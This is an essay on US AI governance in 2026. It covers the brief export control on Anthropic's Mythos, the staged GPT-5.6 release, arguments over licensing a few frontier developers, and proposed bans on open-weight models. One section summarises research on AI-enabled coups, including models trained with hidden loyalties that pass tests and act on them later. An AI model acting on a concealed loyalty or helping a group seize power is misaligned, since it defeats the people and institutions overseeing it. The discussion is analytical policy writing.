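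Nearly 150 security leaders signed Stamos's letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were chiefly worried about cyber defence. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find security flaws in the same program. If the government treats a successful answer as grounds for a recall, American companies have a reason to make their models refuse both.

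EFF also called the order arbitrary, because other models with similar abilities faced only voluntary testing, and argued that software is a form of speech, a principle it had helped establish in the 1990s. It suspected retaliation as well. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and a court had temporarily blocked those sanctions. That history makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove why Lutnick signed the letter, and EFF itself allows that the order may have been a misguided security measure.

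### What process Anthropic had

The letter explained how to apply for a licence. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by then. It argued that recalling every company's models over a narrow bypass like this one would stop nearly all new releases. It supports letting the government block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

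S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this at a House hearing in July. He said other agencies had not reviewed the order because "is informed" letters did not require it. He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he referred members to CAISI for the analysis. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone.

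Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists Anthropic's three commitments in Lutnick's letter of that day: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The firm, which had represented Legion, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

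The most visible technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. It improves security only slightly, since an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. The government may have gained more from Anthropic's promises of earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint testing, though the company had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. Whether those promises prevent an attack will depend on what the testers find.

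### The GPT-5.6 preview

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the delay would give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access.

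OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives some support to that comparison. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, the largest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. It also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI began the preview on 26 June and shared the participants' names with the government. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

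After further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." Axios doesn't mention any flaws found in the extra testing, so it is hard to tell whether the 13-day delay made anyone safer.

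### Voluntary, with a threat behind it

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing. For Anthropic this was literally true, but only for 18 days and only for dealings with foreigners, which the letter made illegal without a licence. OpenAI had no such legal duty and could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any licensing rule.

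But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that might receive a similar letter has a strong reason to wait for a sign of approval. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Fear is probably not their only reason for cooperating, since Leicht thinks that developers are also increasingly alarmed by their own products.

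Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries mainly about secrecy. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other without anyone outside knowing. He raises this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened.

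The administration finished its framework for the voluntary process in early August but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on it said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but excluded all open models, according to another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). An open-weight model as capable as Fable would therefore fall outside the process, even though the government could not recall it once released. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

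## Should only a few companies build frontier AI?

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration influenced who could use two companies' finished models. A stricter policy would decide who may build such models in the first place. The case for keeping that group small has four premises:

1. Frontier models can help people cause harm on a mass scale.
2. The state must prevent some of that harm before a model's release, because punishing people afterwards would come too late.
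3. The state can oversee a few developers better than many.
4. The public can trust those developers and their overseers with the power that a small field gives them.

Someone could believe that frontier models are dangerous and need checks before release, and still want fifty companies to build them under the same checks. The case for limiting the number of companies depends entirely on claims about oversight and trust, and most of the serious disagreement is about those claims.

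### Why the field might be small

Frontier AI could have few developers because it is expensive to build, because the law requires a licence, or because the state runs the only project. People often argue about one of these situations as if it were another.

Cost already keeps most companies out. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. Three months later, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) referred to four main American players. The counts probably differ because there is no agreed standard for how close to the best model a company must come to count as a frontier developer. A newcomer with enough money and skilled staff can still build frontier AI without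 anyone's permission.

Under a licensing law the newcomer would also need an official's permission, and expensive conditions or a slow office could shrink the field further.

In a single state-run project, the government would own or direct the only laboratory, and private rivals would have to join it or stop. Few people have proposed exactly that. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people, but it wanted the government to give contracts to private companies. A state project would also remove the separation between regulator and developer that licensing keeps.

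### Mass harm, and when to prevent it

Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, is the best support for the claim about mass harm. Axios reported a fear that hackers could use such tools to break into the American financial system.

The same report also mentions that companies and government agencies could use Mythos to strengthen their defences. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made the general form of this objection three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that most people are not malicious, so if everyone had the strongest models, far more effort would go into protection than into attack.

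Howard may be right about the numbers, but an attacker needs to find only one security hole, while a hospital has to fix all of its holes and keep working in the meantime. That is a good reason to give defenders a dangerous model first, as Anthropic did. This practice temporarily restricts who uses the model, and any number of companies could follow it.

Howard also argued against regulating models before release. A model only calculates numbers, he wrote, and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so the law should punish harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment. For example, if a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he argued, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

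Securing the printers is a good idea under any policy. But if it replaces checks on models, it leaves the police with too much to do. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covered only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud separately, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next 10,000. Howard's own warnings about theft also count against his view that building a model is harmless. He expected people to use bribery and blackmail to get model weights, which they could do before any release.

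Rules about use can also burden far more people than rules about development. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

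### Are a few developers easier to oversee?

A regulator with fifty people who can test frontier models could assign ten to each of five companies, but with a hundred companies each person would have to cover two. Ball makes the general point that because so few firms build frontier systems, the state can monitor them without a huge increase in its own capacity. He doubts that Congress would fund such an increase, noting that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has bipartisan support but still lacks money and works with outdated computers.

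A small field also makes voluntary arrangements easier. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. These three agreements covered a large part of frontier AI development in the United States.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that a licence would not keep the field small for long. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they point out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement, so the state would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and for smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper. Their example was Falcon, then among the most capable open models, which took 384 Nvidia chips 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's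 prices of $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They estimated less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

They conclude that licensing would keep frontier AI to a few companies for a few years at most. How long depends on how fast the cost of building it falls. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in three years. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a slower decline in image recognition, where the cost of training a program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take about 13 years.

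The frontier has become more expensive even as each capability gets cheaper. Howard put the price of a leading model at around $100 million in 2023 and observed that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford it, since even the smallest had $7 billion in yearly revenue. That price is 1.4% of the smallest company's revenue, whereas a billion dollars, within Ball and Ramakrishnan's range for 2025, is 14%. A licence for the newest and most expensive models might therefore cover only a few developers for a long time. But a licence meant to keep one particular ability out of circulation would have to cover more developers every year as that ability got cheaper, so Kapoor and Narayanan's objection seems to follow from the arithmetic in that case.

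Delay is still useful if people use the time to prepare. Ball describes the frontier as a preview of what many more people, including criminals, will soon have. A year's warning might be enough to repair a web browser, but not to replace the old equipment in every hospital. Foreign developers can shorten the warning. For example, an American licensing requirement would not have bound the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

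Howard went further and called control of training pointless, because gamers around the world could connect their graphics chips and train a model together, though he admitted this would be difficult to organise. He also claimed that only global surveillance of computers, backed by the bombing of unauthorised data centres, could achieve the compliance that licensing advocates wanted. That would be true if the aim were to stop every unlicensed model, but a regulator who wants to know what the five largest developers are doing can achieve a good deal with much less. Ball thinks "a modicum of order" is all that anyone should expect.

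Kapoor and Narayanan also object that, even if enforcement works, one flaw in a model used by thousands of products exposes all of them. The products also share the model's errors of judgement. Suppose five employers use five independent programs to screen applicants, and each program wrongly rejects a good candidate 20% of the time. The chance that all five reject her is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers use the same program and it treats her application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each mistake that gets past the regulator would therefore do more damage, and oversight of a few developers would have to be good enough to make up for that.

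### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for licences in 2023 as an example. Howard warned that a licensing board would become an obvious target for capture, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

This can happen without bribery. Ball explains that companies in complicated technical fields know much more than the officials, who find it hard not to defer to them. A regulator that needs to define a safe training run will probably ask the people who already do them. If they describe their own methods and the regulator writes those into the rules, a newcomer with a cheaper and equally safe method would break the rules.

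Fixed costs can produce the same result even if no company influences the regulator. If tests, audits and paperwork cost each licensed developer $20 million a year, a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI would pay an extra 1%, but one that spends $100 million would pay an extra 20%.

The evidence that AI companies have sought rules for this purpose is mixed. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, who reported the exchange for Semafor, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their concern. But people who sincerely fear AI can still propose rules that suit their company.

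Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025 that the administration's closest approach to regulation was requiring the top few laboratories to share their safety test results. He said the laboratories had not known the requirement was coming and were not all pleased, according to the transcript in Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. His account is good evidence against the charge that the laboratories wrote that rule, but it has little bearing on licences, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had openly requested from the Senate in 2023.

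Ball worries less about AI companies influencing an AI regulator than about other groups doing so. He writes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for protective regulation in recent decades. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies have more to lose from AI, and could press a central regulator to require, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. This kind of regulatory capture would hurt existing AI companies as well as newcomers.

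Ball would therefore let several private bodies compete to oversee developers. The government would authorise the bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. Developers that met their body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. The danger is that developers would pick the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to apply them, and the companies could lobby the government about them as well.

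### Rules for the largest companies

A legislature that wants to supervise frontier AI without shutting out small developers can impose duties only on large companies. Altman has asked for roughly this. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported a December 2024 interview in which he said safety rules for the most powerful systems should affect only OpenAI and "a small handful of others".

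Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, which would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as its spending, whatever the size of any one model. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. In the example above, the $20 million of fixed costs would be at most 2% of a covered company's AI spending, and the company spending $100 million would pay nothing.

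They prefer a law based on spending to one based on a compute threshold, mainly because computation has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a question before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. In mathematics and programming, o1-mini outperformed many frontier models, though it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Both models also did better when given more time to think about a question, and that computation takes place after training. A law based on spending would have covered OpenAI, and so both models, without anyone having to decide whether the computation used for failed training runs or for generating training data should count toward a threshold.

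The method also lets the law deal with dangers that do not come from any single model, such as careless vetting of a new employee who turns out to be a spy. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can quickly make a sound product dangerous. A drug that has passed its trials, by contrast, does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does later.

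A company could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. American banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. So few firms spend close to the threshold that regulators would easily notice if several subsidiaries spending $900 million each suddenly appeared.

The harder problem is that a small company could have a dangerous model. A firm that spent $300 million and used distillation to match last year's frontier models would have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if many firms can do this. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and doubt that strict rules on who may possess a model would work without close international cooperation.

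Their proposal also leaves open how strict the duties should be. They could range from requiring large developers only to disclose what they are doing to regulating them like nuclear power stations, with licences and continuous inspections. Under the stricter version, a successful start-up would need permission to continue once its spending reached $1 billion, so the barrier to competition would come later in a company's growth.

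### Trusting the developers and their overseers

Howard considered unequal access the worst flaw in licensing. The public would get a restricted service, while people inside a few companies could use the full model for any purpose. The split between Fable for the public and Mythos for selected partners is a mild example. Howard argued that if AI became powerful enough, the companies holding the full models might become stronger than any state, and that people seeking power would steal the models or take jobs where they could control them.

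*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this fear could come true. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to himself would no longer need their cooperation. The head of an AI company might instead train models with a hidden loyalty, which would pass the army's tests and act on that loyalty later. Or a small group might keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattack to itself until nobody could resist the group.

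All of this assumes AI more capable than what was on the market in 2025, and a licence alone would not give anyone such systems. But having fewer developers makes it easier for one group to get ahead of everyone else. The three authors recommend that companies check their models for hidden loyalties and share the strongest systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A country with five developers could do all of that, but a country with a single state project could not, because it would have no second supplier and no outside laboratory able to examine the project's work.

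Supporters of licensing can reply that companies and the state would watch each other. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how this might turn out. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI said it had secured the same restrictions in a different way. Anthropic's refusal and the public argument around it did some good if that was true, but if it wasn't, the government got what it wanted from another supplier.

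With fewer suppliers, the government would have found it harder to get around Anthropic's refusal. But if it also issued the licences, it could have threatened to revoke Anthropic's, a much more serious threat than the loss of a military contract. So it isn't clear that a few licensed companies would restrain the state better than the present field does.

The overseers also change with elections. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, remarked that Trump's supporters might be happy with the White House's discretion over AI but would not be if Democrats won in 2028. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI policy before leaving government, complained in June 2026 that nobody, including the officials themselves, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his prediction that officials would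 refuse every request for a public release until some safety standard existed. That prediction proved wrong when Fable and GPT-5.6 reached the public in July, but he was right that companies had no published standard to meet.

A statute with written conditions, deadlines and appeals would deal with much of this, whether it required a licence or only gave the government the power to block. It would do less to limit the companies' power, which they have even without licensing. In August 2026 Altman himself worried that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI while everyone else lost their say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Someone who rejects licensing because it concentrates power still has to explain what would restrain the few companies that can already afford to build these models.

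### What Andreessen said officials told him

Many people know the idea of limiting AI to a few government-controlled companies from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says Biden's officials described it to him as their plan. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz met senior White House staff in May 2024. He later told Joe Rogan that officials had spoken of a few large companies under complete government control and had told him not to bother starting new ones (excerpted in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*). In The Free Press interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he recalled them saying that there would be "two or three big companies working closely with the government", which would protect them from competition and dictate what they did.

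Horowitz gave an earlier and milder version in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a July 2024 podcast episode in which he and Andreessen explained their support for Trump (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). In Techdirt's transcript, Horowitz names the chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo among the officials he and Andreessen had met. He complained that the White House thought it knew start-ups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That view is a forecast about cost, and in the passage Techdirt quotes, Horowitz does not mention officials saying they would forbid anyone to start a company.

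Altman disputed Andreessen's account, telling the same Free Press podcast, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like it. But he did not claim to have attended Andreessen's meetings, and he had a reason to deny such a plan because his company was one of those that would have benefited. Andreessen also had interests at stake, since he invests in start-ups and gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. The Free Press disclosed that Andreessen and his wife had been early investors in the publication.

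Klein played Andreessen's account to Buchanan, who said he had met Andreessen once. When Klein asked whether it matched their conversation, Buchanan neither confirmed nor denied the words Andreessen reported. He said they had talked about start-ups and competition, and pointed to the administration's record. He also said the economics of scale pushed AI towards big companies, and that the administration had in many respects worked against this.

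The public record mostly supports him. In January 2024, four months before the meetings, the White House (2024) held a discussion on how to keep AI markets open to small businesses and new entrants, and listed possible means including publicly funded research and careful government purchasing. Biden's order on AI directed agencies to promote competition. An official report that July found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. This record makes Andreessen's account less likely but doesn't disprove it, because officials can say one thing in public and another in private.

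Sacks revived the story in March 2026, when he replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's remarks and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), from a conservative campaign group, treats his post as support for Andreessen's account. Nothing in the article suggests that Sacks attended the meetings, and he posted at the height of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

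Horowitz and Buchanan confirm that Andreessen met senior officials and discussed start-ups with at least one of them. The source for the statement that the government would allow only two or three companies is Andreessen's memory. An official may have predicted that only a few firms could afford to build frontier models and added that the government would regulate those firms, which Andreessen then understood as a plan to choose them. Techdirt, which is hostile to Andreessen and Horowitz, points out that the administration they backed has since restricted powerful models more than Biden's did. Those restrictions governed who could use Fable and GPT-5.6, but anyone with the money was still free to build a competitor.

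## The different kinds of ban on open-weight models

People use the phrase "ban on open-weight models" for at least five different laws, which could restrict the companies that publish model weights or the people who use them. A legislature could forbid publishing any model's weights, or only those of models above some level of capability or training compute. It could bar models from one country, usually China. It could bar government contractors, or companies in general, from using or hosting models that officials have not approved. Or it could attach conditions to publication that no publisher could meet.

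The table applies each law to three American cases: a university that publishes a small model for reading medical scans, a company that publishes a frontier model, and a start-up that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers.

| Law | University's small model | Company's frontier model | Start-up's Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all publication | Illegal | Illegal | Legal, since the publisher is abroad |
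| Ban above a threshold | Legal | Illegal | Legal, since the publisher is abroad |
| Ban on Chinese models | Legal | Legal | Illegal |
| Ban on use by contractors | Legal | Legal | Illegal for government work |
| Conditions nobody can meet | Legal if the law exempts small models | Illegal in practice | Usually legal |

People who worry about Chinese influence have no reason to stop the university, and a model's origin should matter little to those who worry about biological weapons.

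### Forbidding publication

None of the main frontier AI bills in Congress in 2026 would ban all publication of model weights. Even people who want to halt frontier development may not want such a ban. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) supports the Sanders–Casar bill but argues that stopping frontier AI "does not require banning open weight models". The writer mainly fears AI that improves itself without limit, and thinks that today's open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to start it with them. The writer works for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a commercial reason to exempt them, but the argument does follow from the fear of self-improving AI. Someone who feared homemade pathogens more could reach the opposite conclusion.

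An anonymous claim suggests that some people want a broad ban. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats what a source "close to the Trump administration" told Axios, that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim does not identify the laboratories or the models the ban would cover. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly denied ever advocating a ban.

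Some proposals would ban open weights only for models above a threshold. Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, recommended in *Defense in Depth* (2024) that the government urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences. Özcan and colleagues reject the choice between "open" and "closed" and propose several tiers of release, with developers opening a model only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated. This rule sets no fixed capability limit, so a very capable model could qualify if the evidence were good enough. But the developer has to produce that evidence, and if nobody knows how to do so for a certain class of model, the rule bans open release of that class until someone does.

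S.2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme and then require a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on congress.wiki, the plan would draw on test results, such as whether a model could be used as a weapon or copy itself, and would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. This process could lead to limits on publishing model weights, but Congress would have the test results before it had to decide.

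A threshold for publishing a model's weights has to be more cautious than one for offering a closed service, because the developer cannot take the weights back. Testers must also allow for changes other people will make, since a model that cannot plan a cyberattack on the day of its release may be able to after someone retrains it or connects it to better tools.

A legislature could delay the release of open-weight models instead of banning them permanently. Uren cites a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. If developers had to wait 12 months after a capability first appeared in a closed model before releasing an open-weight model with it, that gap would grow by five to eight months. Defenders would have more time to prepare, and researchers would still eventually get the weights.

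An American delay would not bind foreign developers, however. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, a June 2024 essay from the research laboratory Answer.AI, pointed out that two Chinese open models, Qwen 2 72b and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70b. If Congress had stopped Meta from publishing its model that spring, both Chinese models would still have been available.

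### Conditions that no publisher could meet

The essay was mainly about SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The bill's stated goal was to ensure that nobody released a large model before confirming that it was safe, while still allowing open source to thrive. The essay argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that if legislators fixed this, it would block every large open-source model. Confirming that an open model is safe is difficult because a developer can test the file it publishes but not every version that other people will make from it.

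The final version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but not other copies. It also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a covered model as the developer of a new one. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against that kind of alteration. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court decided how much care was reasonable.

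A rule can have the same effect even if it is not about danger. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* discusses a Californian requirement that AI providers embed in their systems' output a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Someone who has the weights needs only an afternoon to delete the step that adds the disclosure, so no open-weight publisher can meet this requirement. The obligation as a whole applies only as far as it is technically feasible, but the drafters deleted that caveat from the requirement that the disclosure be hard to remove. The post concludes that the text either exempts open weights entirely or makes them illegal to publish in California, and that it is unclear which.

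Liability can also work as a ban. Suppose a million people download a free model, and each download has a one in 100 million chance of leading to $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is:

1,000,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) × $1 billion = $10 million

A company that sells access to a closed model can add the cost of liability to its prices and reduce the risk by closing suspicious accounts. A publisher of free weights can do neither, so if the law made it pay for all the damage, its lawyers would probably tell it not to publish. A rule that made it pay only if it had been careless would be much milder, because the publisher could test the model, document the results and then publish. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, combined permits for advanced AI with a reform of civil liability in model legislation that thezvi discusses in *RTFB*. The legislation also included hardware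 monitoring and emergency powers.

The same issues came up in December, when people disagreed over whether the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would require permission to publish weights and whether it would make developers liable for versions that others had altered.

The sponsors' earlier announcement does not settle either question, because it does not mention open weights. In the announcement, published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A developer could do that before releasing a model's weights. Jacobs promised an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but that power would be of little use once thousands of people had downloaded one.

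As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill falls between allowing free release and requiring a licence. Open-weight developers would not need approval to publish a model but, like any other developer, would have to wait for the government's evaluators to test it.

Liability for altered versions would be a greater obstacle because it would never end. Large companies could continue to publish if they were liable only for the file that the evaluators tested, but few developers would take the risk if they were liable for anything that anyone later made from it. The sponsors could avoid this by ending the developer's liability once somebody else removed the safeguards, though critics would object that this is when the model becomes dangerous. The text is not final, and Representative Don Beyer, the third sponsor, said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on it.

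### Hawley's import ban

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. The bill would have banned imports of any AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, exports of American AI to China, and research with Chinese institutions. Anyone who wilfully violated the import ban could have gone to prison for up to 20 years, the maximum under existing export-control law. Congress has not passed the bill.

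The bill's wording is broad enough to cover model weights, and some news coverage said it threatened people who download DeepSeek with prison. It would have banned Chinese AI, both open and closed, but would not have stopped Meta or a university from publishing a model.

A law of this kind has to define when a model stops being Chinese. An American company could download Alibaba's Qwen, train it further on its own data and sell the result under another name. Counting that model as Chinese would extend the law to many products whose customers don't know where the model came from, but exempting it would let companies get around the ban with a little extra training.

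The purpose of the ban also matters. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, sees nearly identical arguments in the campaigns against Chinese models and TikTok. The argument about data collection applies poorly to models that users run themselves. TikTok's Chinese owner could collect data because it ran the service, whereas a hospital that runs Kimi on its own machines sends nothing to Moonshot, the company that makes it. Officials can still worry about hidden behaviour trained into the weights, or about depending on a foreign supplier for improvements. The right response to those worries is to inspect the models and develop alternatives. The worries are strongest where a failure would do the most damage.

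### The dispute over Kimi K3

Eighteen months after Hawley's bill, a stronger Chinese model revived the idea of restrictions. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Uren reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on Frontend Code Arena, a test of website programming. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful proprietary ones.

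American officials responded before the promised release date. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built an advanced in-house system for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that distillation was theft, and later wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

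According to Masnick, the initial allegation was that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. That is hard to believe because Fable 5 was public only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of public access in total to collect answers, train on them and test the result. The dates do not rule out distillation from older American models, which would be enough to make Kratsios's statement true.

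Distillation may also explain less than the officials implied. Dean Ball, who by then worked for a competitor, OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, also thought people overstated distillation's effect, and said changes in how companies train models were making it less important.

Masnick rejects the word "theft". He compares distillation to learning from someone else's work and points out that Anthropic paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. That history makes Anthropic a less sympathetic victim, but it does not answer the company's complaint, since a customer who agrees not to train a competing model on Claude's answers and then does so has broken a contract. The remedy is to penalize the company responsible, whereas forbidding uninvolved people to use the model would go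 much further.

The measures Bessent mentioned would mainly have targeted Moonshot. American suppliers need a licence to sell certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Adding Moonshot to the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading K3. Treasury sanctions can go further and prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all. Whether those sanctions could apply to a file that anyone can copy for free is a separate legal question.

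Uren describes reports that the Chinese government might also control the export of new open-weight models. Until then, publishing open weights had suited both the government, which presented AI as a benefit to all humankind, and the companies. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that being open was necessary "for people to use our models". Uren expects the government's attitude to change as the models become better at hacking, because users can easily remove their safeguards and the government is unlikely to tolerate the resulting disorder. If he is right, Chinese export controls would do more than any American import ban to keep new Chinese weights from Americans, because the controls would stop the files before anyone abroad could copy them.

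### What has happened since July

The US government has since acted against Chinese developers more than against their published models. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using overseas data centres of this kind to get around limits on importing chips.

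Neither step makes it illegal to download or run K3, but the chip rule could reduce the supply of future models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all its overseas computing power.

In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restrictions on users of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models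 later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

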